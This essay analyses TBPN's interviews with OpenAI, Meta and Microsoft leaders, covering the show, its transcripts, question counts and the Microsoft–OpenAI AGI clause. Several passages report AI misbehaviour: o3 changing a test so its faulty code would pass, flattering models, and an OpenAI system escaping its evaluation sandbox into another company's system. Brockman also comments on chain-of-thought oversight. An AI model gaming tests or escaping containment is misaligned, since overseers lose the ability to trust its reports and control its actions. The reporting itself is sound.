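# TBPN's interviews with AI lab leaders and big-tech chief executives

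## The show, its hosts and the record of its interviews

TBPN, the Technology Business Programming Network, is an American talk show about technology and business that John Coogan and Jordi Hays present live for three hours every weekday. Coogan co-founded the meal-replacement company Soylent and the nicotine-gum company Lucy, and later worked at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. Hays ran a YouTube advertising company and then Party Round, which helped start-ups raise money, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires tech industry podcast company TBPN* (2026). Neither had a background in journalism. Between August 2025 and February 2026 they interviewed Sam Altman and other leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as well as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. OpenAI bought the show in April 2026. Altman had invested in Soylent and has been friendly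 with Coogan for more than a decade, according to Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026).

The show started in October 2024 as the Technology Brothers Podcast. In March 2025 the hosts renamed it TBPN and began streaming it on X and YouTube from 11 am to 2 pm Pacific time. They also release each full episode as a podcast, along with short clips and *Diet TBPN*, a cut of under thirty minutes. In Newcomer Pod's *John Coogan on Selling TBPN to OpenAI, Sam Altman & the Future* (2026), Coogan said that the two hosts spent most of the first couple of hundred hours reacting to posts and headlines. Guests then widened the show's reach by sharing clips of themselves, so a fair number of the people who saw an executive on TBPN probably saw only an extract.

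The show is styled after sports television, with a giant gong for funding rounds. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5, one host opened with a mock match preview in which OpenAI's executives were the offence. The defence included rival AI models, Elon Musk's fans and "the doomers", slang for people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. The host said the doomers had "had a terrible season".

The audience is small. The Next Web (2026) put it at around 70,000 viewers an episode across all platforms, and in April 2026 the show had about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube. Coogan has said the small size is deliberate. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Bought a Livestream No One Watches* relays a LinkedIn post in which he put the core audience at about 200,000 founders, executives and others in technology and finance. The head of a trillion-dollar company would presumably give the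 show half an hour because of its influence with technology and venture capital insiders.

Advertising pays for the show, and the hosts often joke about how much of it there is. The show took in roughly $5 million in revenue in 2025 and was aiming for around $30 million in 2026, according to *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions* (Shontell, 2026). The hosts read sponsors' messages aloud between items. Just over a minute before Nadella's interview, one of them broke off to promote Cognition, which makes an AI software engineer called Devin. Coogan has recalled reading an advertisement for Ramp, a corporate-card company, before Zuckerberg came on. In an October 2025 interview, Altman joked about the temptation to say things that would move the on-screen ticker from Polymarket, a prediction market that also sponsored the show.

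TBPN's page for the Nadella episode lists 22 sponsors, including Cognition and Google's Gemini, which competes with Microsoft's AI assistant. Gemini also sponsored both Altman episodes. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft are not listed as sponsors of the episodes in which their own executives spoke, so the lists provide no evidence that guests paid to appear. But many of the sponsors sell AI products or sell to companies that do, which gives the show some reason to keep the subject exciting.

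### The vocabulary of the interviews

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, but speakers on the show use the term in different ways. Shortly before Nadella came on, one of the hosts told viewers that the definition was "very much in flux". The economist Tyler Cowen had said on an earlier episode that AGI already existed. The host added that others thought current systems were too "spiky" to count, meaning very strong at some tasks and unreliable at others (also called "jagged"). On the day GPT-5 launched, the hosts read out a stricter test from roon, a pseudonymous poster on X. To pass it, an AI would have to be able to learn to run a petrol station for a year without a team of scientists collecting petrol-station data for it.

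These differences can be worth a lot of money. Under the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI announced on the day of Nadella's interview, OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft until an independent expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI.

Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The hosts tend to discuss it half-jokingly. In TBPN's *We're Interviewing OpenAI Leadership All Day* (2025), the show's newsletter for GPT-5 day, Coogan joked about asking a superintelligent AI how to build another one and then taking the answer to Meta for $100 million a year. More seriously, he doubted that any system could answer every question if companies and workers permanently kept some knowledge secret and out of the training data, and nobody could derive it from the laws of physics.

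Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that AI companies use to train and run their models. Executives often talk about it because of scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how language models improve as compute, data and model size grow. If more spending buys a fairly predictable improvement, chief executives as well as engineers have to consider how much to spend. In an early November 2025 episode of TBPN, the hosts argued over how OpenAI could meet $1.4 trillion of commitments, about a hundred times its annual revenue on the figures they were using.

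A fast takeoff is a rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, over days to months rather than years. The idea came up at Meta Connect, Meta's annual product event, when the hosts discussed a report that China had told its largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip. One host reasoned that a government expecting the jump that year would take every chip it could get and worry about domestic manufacturing later. The ban therefore looked like evidence that Beijing expected something slower. (It is weak evidence, since a government could also simply have misjudged how good its own chips were.)

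AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by acting against their makers' intentions. The "doomers" in the mock match preview are one camp of people who worry about such harm, though most of them would not choose that label.

### Dates, places and occasions

| Date | Guests | Occasion | Broadcast from | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Mark Chen, Greg Brockman, Sarah Friar, Max Schwarzer and Brad Lightcap of OpenAI | Launch of GPT-5 | TBPN's daily stream | Chen 31 minutes, Brockman 34, Friar 20, Schwarzer 16, Lightcap 17 |
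| 17 September 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Alexandr Wang, Andrew Bosworth and six other Meta executives | Meta Connect, where Meta presented new smart glasses | Meta's headquarters, Menlo Park | Zuckerberg 12 minutes, Wang 7, Bosworth 15 |
| 10 October 2025 | Sam Altman and Bill Peebles of OpenAI | Ten days after the launch of Sora, OpenAI's video app | TBPN's daily stream | Separate episode, no timestamps |
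| 28 October 2025 | Satya Nadella of Microsoft | GitHub Universe, a conference for software developers, and a new Microsoft–OpenAI agreement | Fort Mason, San Francisco | 36 minutes |
| 5 February 2026 | Sam Altman | Launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model | TBPN's studio | 37 minutes |

The lengths come from the timestamps on TBPN's episode pages. They run from the start of one item to the start of the next, so they may include a little chat or advertising.

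The news that the hosts read out dates TBPN's Meta Connect episode to Wednesday 17 September. Nvidia's shares had fallen that Wednesday, and its chief executive was speaking to reporters in London during Donald Trump's state visit. The date of the first Altman interview comes from TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman and Bill Peebles on Sora's launch* (2025), and it fits with Altman's remark on air that Sora was ten days old. TBPN billed that conversation as "a rare live interview". Altman therefore appeared at least once in 2025, before the longer and better-known interview of February 2026.

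Every date in the table falls on or near a launch or event held by a guest's company. On 7 August, Altman presented GPT-5 at 10 am, the show went live at 11, and the newsletter listed Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, for 11:30. TBPN's page for the episode lists fifteen guests that day. Five were from OpenAI, and most of the other ten were founders of companies with AI coding products. Altman was not among the fifteen. At Meta Connect, nine of the thirteen guests worked for Meta. The hosts said they had already tried Meta's devices in three demonstrations, the first a few months earlier.

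This kind of timing helps the show get access, but it also narrows the agenda. After the joke about the Polymarket ticker in October, one host told Altman and Peebles that they were there to talk about Sora, "so none of the other topics". The host was being playful, and a question about compute still came up, but most of what followed was about Sora.

In Nadella's case, by contrast, the news that day was a contract with AGI written into its terms. The hosts spent much of the eighteen minutes before the interview reading those terms aloud and choosing what to ask. So whether a launch or announcement pushes a conversation towards product talk depends on what the company has just announced.

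The February 2026 episode came on the day OpenAI released its coding model and just after Anthropic, the rival lab that makes the Claude models, published advertisements mocking the idea of adverts in chatbots. TBPN's *Sam Altman Breaks Down Codex 5.3, Responds to Anthropic's Attack Ads* (2026) mentions both in its headline. Straight after Altman, the hosts spoke for about 27 minutes to Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, about a new Anthropic model.

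Douglas does not run Anthropic, and it is harder to establish whether its chief executive, Dario Amodei, came on the show in 2025. The same is true of the heads of the other leading labs, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. TBPN's standing description of the show names Zuckerberg, Altman, Nadella and the investor Mark Cuban as past guests, and press accounts of the sale give much the same names. TBPN would probably have advertised an interview with Musk or Hassabis, so the omission is some evidence that they did not appear. But these are lists of highlights from a programme that sometimes books fifteen people in a day, and they don't rule out an appearance by any of the three.

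### The transcripts

Transistor, the podcast's hosting company, publishes a machine-generated transcript with each episode. These transcripts are the fullest written record of the interviews, but they have faults that limit what anyone can safely quote.

The transcripts' worst fault is that they number the speakers without naming them. Sometimes a remark identifies a speaker. In the October interview with Altman, Speaker 3 teases Speaker 1 about a setting in Sora and says that "John" made it, so Speaker 1 is Coogan. The numbering does not carry over between episodes, though. In TBPN's transcript for 5 February 2026, Speaker 2 is probably Coogan, because Speaker 2 delivers the opening patter that Coogan usually delivers. There is also a third regular speaker, a colleague called Tyler, who explained GPT-5's benchmark scores on launch day. Where nobody uses a name, "the hosts" is the most precise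 attribution that is still accurate.

The software also puts words under the wrong speaker's number. In the October transcript, what looks like the start of a host's question ("Do you think there's a world") appears under Peebles's number. The next words are Altman's, and he is already answering something else.

Misheard words in the transcripts are mostly harmless. The show's own name appears as "TVPN", Peebles becomes "Peoples", and Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in July 2019, is dated 2039. Numbers are more of a problem, because a wrong one can look plausible. On GPT-5 launch day, Tyler compared the model's score on a reasoning test with the 66.7% scored by xAI's Grok 4, which the transcript gives as "Grok 466.7". In the October transcript, Altman talks about trying to buy "10 gigawatts an hour" of power for the following year. Gigawatts already measure a rate, so the phrase makes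 no sense as written, but it is unclear from the text whether Altman misspoke or the software misheard him.

The short summaries of each guest at the top of the episode pages require even more caution. The one for Douglas contains the phrase "In the transcript", which suggests that a person, or more likely a program, wrote it from the transcript. The summaries are useful for finding a topic but not as evidence of a guest's wording.

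A transcript also loses all tone. Coogan made this point about a different programme, a podcast on which the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman how OpenAI would pay for its compute. Coogan found Altman's answer "totally reasonable" when he first listened to it, but thought it came across much worse on video, where he could see the body language.

The hosts, too, do not always mean what they argue. Coogan told Newcomer that the two keep helmets in the studio, one for the "steel man" (the strongest version of a view) and one for the "straw man", and put them on to take sides in a debate when they actually agree. In a transcript, a position that a host argues in a helmet looks the same as a sincere one. Coogan's newsletter essays are safer evidence of his own views, since they carry his name and nobody had to transcribe them.

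## What OpenAI's leaders said: the GPT-5 launch and the Altman interview

On the morning of 7 August 2025, TBPN's newsletter ran a short essay by Coogan called "Secret Superintelligence". It began with the joke about asking a superintelligent AI how to build another one. Coogan conceded that nobody expected GPT-5 to explain how OpenAI had made it, because OpenAI guards its methods closely. When Meta began hiring OpenAI's researchers, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told his staff it felt as if something had been stolen. Coogan took this as a reference to trade secrets.

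He then extended the idea to ordinary work. People who are good at a job often use small tricks that their managers don't know about, and they may not notice them either. None of this reaches the open web, so AI companies can't train on it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel often describes the problem of continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job after training) as a roadblock to superintelligence. Coogan thought that problem was easier to solve than permanent secrecy, which was why he doubted that any system could answer every question. The essay ends with the old puzzle about whether God can make a stone too heavy for him to lift.

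The argument is sound against an AI that can answer every question, but superintelligence doesn't usually mean that. The best human experts don't know their competitors' secrets, and an AI could be much better than all of them without knowing those secrets either. An AI that kept learning on the job could also pick up many tricks of the trade, as a new employee does, so Coogan's two obstacles are probably less separate than he suggests.

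Hays offered a more cynical theory on air about what the secret might be. A company could encourage the belief that superintelligence was weeks away, let its rivals spend billions competing on raw intelligence, and meanwhile build a consumer app with billions of users. Neither host asked Chen or Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about this theory.

### Progress towards AGI

Coogan did put his own puzzle to Brockman: "Must a superintelligence be able to explain how to build superintelligence?" Brockman never said yes or no. He said that models were already helping OpenAI to produce the next generation of models, and then turned to how people could supervise work too difficult for them to check. If a model writes a 10,000-line program, a person will struggle to review it. A less capable model that people trust, or a team of reviewing agents, could do the checking instead. (An agent is an AI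 system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.)

In reply to a riddle about trade secrets, Brockman also argued for protecting the "chain of thought", the working that a model writes out before it answers. He said developers should not train the chain of thought to look good, because that would put pressure on the model to hide its reasoning, and people could no longer see what it was doing. This was the most substantial statement about safety that either he or Chen made that day.

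Coogan followed up on the secrets but not the supervision. He asked how much knowledge an AI could reach by reasoning alone and how much it would have to discover in the world. Brockman answered "all of the above". He said models, like people, should learn from what others have tried and also run their own experiments, which meant moving from sealed training environments to the real world. Coogan remarked that owning the dominant consumer app would help with that, and Hays changed the subject to Washington.

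(A second transcript, published with TBPN's *OpenAI LIVE* (2025), credits these answers to Chen, who had left the stream almost half an hour earlier.)

Hays had asked Chen what it would take for AI to make novel discoveries. Chen replied that models were already creative in some ways, and that their solutions to contest problems had surprised him. In mathematics, he said, some people build theories and others solve the well-defined problems that arise from those theories. He expected AI to contribute to the second kind of work first. He said the ultimate goal was to automate some of OpenAI's own research. That remark deserved a follow-up, because people usually expect a fast takeoff to come from AI that improves AI, but Coogan asked about GPT-5's architecture instead.

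Chen talked about "organizational AI" rather than describing the architecture. Organizational AI is the top level on OpenAI's scale of progress towards AGI, at which many specialised agents work together like a company's staff. Coogan picked up the word "specialization" and asked how businesses could get GPT-5 tuned to their own problems.

### Training and compute

The hosts asked more persistently about scale. Coogan asked Chen whether faster reasoning would come from better algorithms or better chips. Chen said his team concentrated on simple algorithms that could make use of a lot of compute, but that OpenAI also learned from the many outsiders working out how to run its open models quickly. When Hays asked about efficiency, Chen said it had become a bigger focus in the previous couple of months, but neither host pressed him for figures.

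Coogan asked Brockman about the talk of a "wall" in pre-training, the stage at which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. Companies were now putting compute into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, and Coogan asked whether a third scaling curve would follow. Brockman said there already was one, the compute a model uses while working on an answer, and that gains from all three multiply. He thought engineers could overcome the walls. He compared the problem to building a rocket ten times bigger, which might need a hundred times the precision but relies on the same science.

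Some of his confidence came from OpenAI's history. He said the company had tried many things and found that scale was what worked, rather than setting out to prove it. An early agent for the video game Dota ran on about 16 processor cores over a weekend, and it kept improving as the team added more cores. Around the same time, Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever estimated how much compute AGI might require and concluded that they would have to build very large, very expensive computers.

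Hays then asked about infrastructure, and Brockman described partnerships with Oracle and SoftBank and the work of coordinating huge numbers of chips. Coogan asked whether the next thing to track might be the compute people use to run AI rather than train it. Brockman liked the idea. He said the final measure was how much AI benefits everyone, with revenue as an imperfect proxy.

Coogan seemed unpersuaded about scale, writing in the next morning's TBPN newsletter, *The Implications of GPT-5*, that the current scaling regime was clearly "maxed out" and that building ever larger training clusters was probably not the way forward. Altman gave something like OpenAI's reply on the show six months later, saying that models improve with the logarithm of the resources that go into them, so each further step takes a multiple of the last one's resources. He added that nobody who predicted a plateau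 had looked right for more than a couple of months. Progress since then has supported Altman's general point. By September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Coogan's narrower claim about training clusters remains unsettled, because the gains could have come from elsewhere.

Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, explained how the belief in scale affects OpenAI's finances. The company has to choose its compute two or three years ahead, before it knows which products will bring in revenue, so investors should expect losses for a while. Its first large cluster with Microsoft had used perhaps 20 megawatts, and it was now planning in gigawatts. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, but Friar said that funding everything by selling shares was expensive and that the company would look for other kinds of funding.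 Hays asked her three questions in a row, about the timing of fundraising, the choice of data-centre partners and whether OpenAI pushed those partners to build more than it had promised to buy. Hays did not question Brockman's remarks on supervising AI as closely.

Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, also discussed OpenAI's business, according to TBPN Digest's *Brad Lightcap on GPT-5's cross-industry impact, productivity gains, and OpenAI's enterprise adoption* (2025). OpenAI had priced GPT-5 the same as its older reasoning model, o3, and business seats had grown from 3 million to 5 million since June. Lightcap admitted that most companies had given staff access to ChatGPT but had not yet redesigned any work around it.

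### Safety on launch day

Neither host asked Chen or Brockman a question that was mainly about safety. Chen raised a safety problem himself when Coogan asked what OpenAI learned from users' behaviour. He said that a company that just boosts the answers people like ends up with a model that flatters them. It might tell someone in the wrong that the other person was "gaslighting" them. OpenAI had rolled back changes that produced this behaviour, and Chen didn't want ChatGPT to turn into "engagement bait" in three or four years. The hosts jokingly flattered him in response. Hays then compared the problem to a friend who hears only one side of a story, and asked about efficiency next.

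Max Schwarzer, who led post-training, the stage that shapes how a finished model behaves, took the direct questions. Hays asked him whether OpenAI's new safety work covered models that encourage false beliefs. Schwarzer said the forthcoming paper addressed a different problem, how to train a model to be as helpful as possible without saying anything dangerous. He said OpenAI separately trained models not to lead users down bad paths, and had become much more serious about this in recent months as people came to rely on ChatGPT. Hays said he thought this reliance should be a large part of the conversation about safety, and Coogan then asked about enterprise customers.

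Coogan later asked about reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Schwarzer said GPT-5 was "dramatically less deceptive" than o3. Asked for an example, he described o3 changing a test so that its faulty code would pass. Coogan called this "kind of cheeky", and the two men admitted they had done the same as programmers. The follow-up question made the problem easy to understand, but nobody asked how OpenAI had measured the improvement, or what deception might look like in a model doing more important work than a coding exercise.

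### Altman in February 2026

Altman's interview of 5 February had more jokes and covered more ground. In TBPN's *FULL INTERVIEW* (2026), Coogan asked what Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts got wrong about adverts in chatbots. Altman said OpenAI's first principle was to keep adverts out of the text the model writes, and users would rightly leave if OpenAI did what Anthropic's adverts showed. He objected to "using a deceptive ad to criticize deceptive ads", though he found the ad funny and thought it captured the most annoying parts of ChatGPT's personality. He also noticed that Anthropic had left itself room to change its mind.

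This answers the charge about where adverts would appear. It doesn't address a slower effect, which is that advertising gives a company a reason to keep people chatting for longer. That is close to what Chen had worried about on the same show. Neither host brought it up. Coogan said that the criticism in their world was that OpenAI hadn't launched adverts early enough. (It had not yet begun testing them.)

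Altman was keener to talk about GPT-5.3-Codex, released that morning. He called it the best coding model in the world and said it was much faster than its predecessor. Its newest feature let people correct it in the middle of a job lasting several hours. He said current models don't learn a job from feedback as a new colleague does, so they have to get it right the first time or accept corrections along the way.

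Altman expected many people to manage a team of agents and to hand over larger pieces of work as the agents improved. Coogan asked whether this made it harder to read the chart kept by METR, an independent evaluator, which tracks how long a task AI can complete. Altman agreed that no chart in AI lasts more than a few years. Agents were already getting around their limits by splitting up a job and delegating the parts. He suggested that a company might eventually have a single AI that it could tell to launch a new product.

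Altman thought that, for the time being, better tools mattered more than greater intelligence, because models could already do far more than most people got out of them, a gap he called a "capability overhang". Much of the world still asked ChatGPT basic questions. His evidence was mostly his own experience with OpenAI's new Codex app. He found that a little polish had made a large difference, and he had used the app to build a to-do list that tries to complete its own tasks. The claim is plausible, but it also suited a company launching tools that week, and the hosts adopted the phrase without testing the claim.

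Coogan asked whether energy or chips was the bigger bottleneck to growth. Altman said it goes back and forth, and that at the time it was chips. He said markets might fix the shortage on their own, but he thought it would be good for society to decide to pay for more chip-making capacity. When Hays asked whether data centres in space would supply much of OpenAI's compute within ten years, Altman replied, "I wish Elon luck."

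Just before that, Coogan had asked whether a model's IQ has an upper bound. Altman said he didn't know how to think about that yet. He then imagined an AI that invents new science and runs companies, and predicted that living with it would feel less strange than it sounds because people care mostly about other people. An AI that runs companies raises the question of who controls it, but the next question was the one about space.

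Altman touched on issues related to safety a few times without being asked about it. He said corporate customers worried most about the security of their data and about agents sharing information they shouldn't. When Hays mentioned that thousands of viewers were posting about GPT-4o, an older model some had become attached to, Altman said relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more". The conversation then moved to GDP.

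### Counting the questions

Each turn in which a host asks the guest for information or an opinion counts as one question in the table, however many questions it contains. Greetings, jokes, interruptions, requests to confirm a detail and remarks without a question don't count. Each question goes under its main subject. The AGI column includes questions about how far AI's abilities could go, and the last category covers how developers build and measure models, plus one question about government policy. The table has no count for Lightcap because TBPN Digest's summary of his interview doesn't reproduce the questions.

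| Guest | Products and business | Compute | AGI or superintelligence | Safety | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| Brockman | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Friar | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Schwarzer | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Altman | 27 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 33 |

Someone else applying the rule would probably classify a few questions differently. Coogan's question to Altman about AI bots on social media, counted here as a product question, is the one most likely to move to safety, which would give Altman one safety question out of 33. The guests' jobs explain part of the pattern, since a finance chief will get questions about money and Schwarzer was responsible for the model's behaviour. They don't explain it for Altman, who answers for the whole company. The table also doesn't measure the length or quality of the answers, so it misses Brockman's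 comments on supervision.

### What Altman said when asked about safety

In an interview with Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, published on 15 September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case, meaning an evidence-backed argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it follows human intent. He said the company had to be willing to pause or slow down until it had one. In February he had told TBPN that the new capabilities he most wanted to prioritise were coding and science, to accelerate "all kinds of research, AI and otherwise", and he had not made this conditional on a safety case.

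Between the GPT-5 launch and the Altman interview, an OpenAI system escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, during an evaluation and got into another company's system. Altman called this OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. OpenAI had also paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. Altman accepted Fortune's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but thought that arguing over the exact threshold distracted from how capable the models had become.

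So the contrast with February doesn't show that Altman was hiding his views on TBPN. He may have changed his mind after the escape, or he might have given much the same answer in February if either host had asked. The transcript doesn't show which, though the escape probably explains much of the contrast.

In late October, John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked Altman over a beer whether it had been a mistake to train models specifically in cybersecurity skills. Altman acknowledged the complaint and said the field had not done a great job of explaining why the technology's potential downsides were worth it (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*). He was criticizing the field's explanations more than the training itself, but the exchange shows that a relaxed, friendly interview can still address safety.

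## What Zuckerberg and Nadella said at their companies' events

Mark Zuckerberg joined the hosts late in the broadcast from Meta Connect. He answered five questions, counted the same way as for OpenAI's leaders. Two mentioned superintelligence, and none was about risk.

### Glasses and personal superintelligence

In TBPN's transcript, Coogan began by asking what developers would be able to build for Meta's new display glasses. Zuckerberg said there were two platforms, the glasses and the neural band. The band is a wristband that picks up muscle signals so the wearer can control the display with small hand movements. He thought it might eventually control other things, such as a television.

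Hays asked how Meta had realised so early that glasses and AI belonged together. Zuckerberg gave three reasons for expecting glasses to become the next major computing platform. Wearers can stay in the moment with someone instead of looking down at a phone. An AI in the glasses can see what the wearer sees and hear what they hear. Only glasses can mix realistic holograms with the physical world.

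Coogan then asked what "personal superintelligence" meant in the longer term. This is Meta's name for its aim of giving each person a very capable AI. Coogan asked, for example, whether he could take a picture of Zuckerberg's watch and have the AI order one for his business partner. Zuckerberg was more interested in an AI that runs all the time instead of waiting for a request. It would follow the wearer's conversations, work out what the wearer ought to know, and show it "in the corner of your vision". He said he often noticed during a conversation that he was missing information or needed to check something with a third person.

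This would be useful, but very little of it requires superintelligence. A good assistant speaking through an earpiece could do most of it. Zuckerberg mainly described an AI that is always present and knows a lot about its owner.

AI glasses that follow the wearer's conversations also listen to everyone the wearer talks to. Zuckerberg said people would be able to turn the AI off, but he meant the person wearing the glasses. Earlier in the broadcast, the hosts had discussed a similar problem with a camera for constant live streaming, made by a start-up called Waves. The camera had annoyed many people online because its owner could switch off the light that warns others about recording. Neither host mentioned this to Zuckerberg. Coogan asked him what would happen to brands once every customer had a superintelligence. Zuckerberg thought brands would matter more, since people who know everything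 about a product still have to decide whom to trust.

The last question was about virtual reality and how many pairs of glasses people would own. Zuckerberg compared augmented reality to the phone and virtual reality to the television. He also mentioned the small amount of compute that fits inside a pair of glasses.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and the head of its superintelligence lab, had used the word "superintelligence" in a stronger sense about half an hour earlier. Coogan asked him to pitch the lab to an imaginary recruit. Wang said that Meta had everything it needed to achieve superintelligence and that there were "no obstacles". He said the business could support hundreds of billions of dollars of compute, and Meta's apps could bring the result to everyone on the planet. His team had about 100 people, and he said other labs were about ten times bigger. He thought wearing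 a superintelligence on your face would feel like gaining 100 IQ points.

Coogan asked Wang how he was thinking about "research, safety, product". Wang replied that he had split the team into infrastructure, research and product. Neither host pointed out that he hadn't mentioned safety. The omission is weak evidence about Meta's priorities, because Hays had cut in with a remark about Meta's enormous reach and Wang may have been responding to that.

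### The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI

Satya Nadella's interview took place six weeks later. That morning, Microsoft (2025) announced that it held roughly 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion. Under the companies' contract, OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. In return for this and other terms, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute.

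Several of the terms depended on AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and its share of OpenAI's revenue would last until AGI. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI had arrived. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if AGI came first. The expert panel that would verify AGI was new. Previously OpenAI could declare AGI alone, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had worried it would do so too early.

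OpenAI and Microsoft had used very different definitions of AGI over the years. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, starts with the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is based on economically valuable work. He then cites a news report that a 2023 agreement had tied AGI to a financial measure, the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits.

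OpenAI's payments to Microsoft stopped depending on AGI before any panel had to rule on whether it had been achieved. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Then, on 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to the models still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the wording the same way. They are probably right about the revenue share. But Microsoft didn't say what had happened to the panel or to its own rights over research methods, so AGI could still matter in those parts of the contract.

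Microsoft made $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in one quarter, nearly 11% of its revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026).

### Nadella on AGI

In TBPN's interview, Nadella first described Microsoft's original $1 billion investment in OpenAI, including Bill Gates's warning that he would burn the money. One host then asked whether he had a personal definition of AGI. The other said that nearly every point in the deal was tied to OpenAI declaring AGI, and asked how Nadella imagined the expert panel would decide. "We'll put you guys on the panel," Nadella said. The hosts had made a similar joke before he arrived, naming Joe Rogan as the first panellist. Nadella never explained how the panel would work, and the hosts didn't ask again.

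He disliked the term AGI, which he said had become "a bit of a nonsensical word" because everyone defines it differently and the definitions keep changing. He thought Altman agreed. He called today's AI exceptional but jagged, and borrowed the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's point that even exponential progress in one strong area doesn't fix the weak ones. Those improve one "nine" of reliability at a time, at a linear or even slower rate. He concluded that the industry should aim for broad intelligence first and "forget" general intelligence for now.

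Nadella wanted AI for office work that people could trust to two, three and then four nines of reliability, meaning it works 99%, 99.9% and then 99.99% of the time. He said nobody could claim anything like general intelligence until AI reached that level.

The following numbers are an illustration, not his. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. An AI that gets 99% of steps right will finish the task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% it finishes about 90% of the time, and at 99.99% about 99%. So a system can look excellent in a short demonstration and still fail most of the time at a long job. For a 1,000-step task, the AI needs one more nine in its per-step accuracy to do equally well.

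Real agents can do better than this, since they can run tests and fix some of their own mistakes. Each extra nine also cuts the error rate tenfold, which in this example lets the AI handle tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. If progress is "linear", with nines arriving at a steady pace, the length of task that AI can manage grows exponentially. Nadella's argument supports patience only if the nines come more and more slowly, or if a few weak areas stay weak while everything else improves. He may have meant both, but the hosts didn't ask how quickly Microsoft was gaining nines.

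They also didn't mention that Microsoft had a financial interest in the answer. Under the deal announced that day, the arrival of AGI would have ended Microsoft's revenue share and exclusive rights, so Nadella had a good reason to set the bar high. He may still have been sincere. He had told Patel much the same thing early in 2025, in *Satya Nadella — Microsoft’s AGI plan & quantum breakthrough*, where he called a company announcing its own AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10% a year. But Microsoft had a similar interest then, so his consistency is only weak evidence of sincerity.

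The answer is milder in *Diet TBPN*, the short version of the show, which keeps the comments about jagged intelligence and the nines but leaves out the remark about a nonsensical word.

### Whether a fast takeoff had become less likely

One of the hosts drew an optimistic conclusion from the nines. He said people in technology had been unsure whether superintelligence would "come out of the lab tomorrow" and lead to a fast takeoff, but now there seemed to be more room for Microsoft to add nines to its products and for entrepreneurs to build on them. Nadella agreed that a lot was left to invent.

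Nadella then questioned the conventional wisdom that intelligence is the logarithm of compute, a view Altman later expressed to the hosts. "Who the heck knows, man?" Nadella said. He said a researcher might come up with an approach nobody had thought of, and he expected new breakthroughs in pre-training and continued gains from reinforcement learning.

This is a good reason to be unsure about the value of a very large data centre, but not to expect slow progress. A breakthrough that got much more intelligence out of existing chips would make a sudden jump more likely, because nobody would have to wait for new buildings and power stations.

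The host's remark may well have described the mood in October 2025 accurately, but it was a poor guide to what would happen next. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

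A few days later, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update reported that all its contributors now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. It put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

Neither publication shows that a fast takeoff has begun. A doubling of speed is far short of a jump over days or months, METR studied only one company, and the second document is a forecast. But the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, the expected route to a fast takeoff, is stronger now than when the host spoke. Nadella's point about nines of reliability doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because an AI could be very good at AI research, where computers can check much of the work, long before it is reliable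 at all other office work.

### Paying for compute

The hosts asked Nadella more directly about money. When one of them asked whether deal-making had become a more valuable skill in technology, Nadella talked about efficiency. He said that if intelligence comes down to "tokens per dollar per watt", the industry has to improve every part of that. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. He mentioned better chips, then generating energy and putting up buildings faster, and said he now knew more about cooling systems than he had ever expected to.

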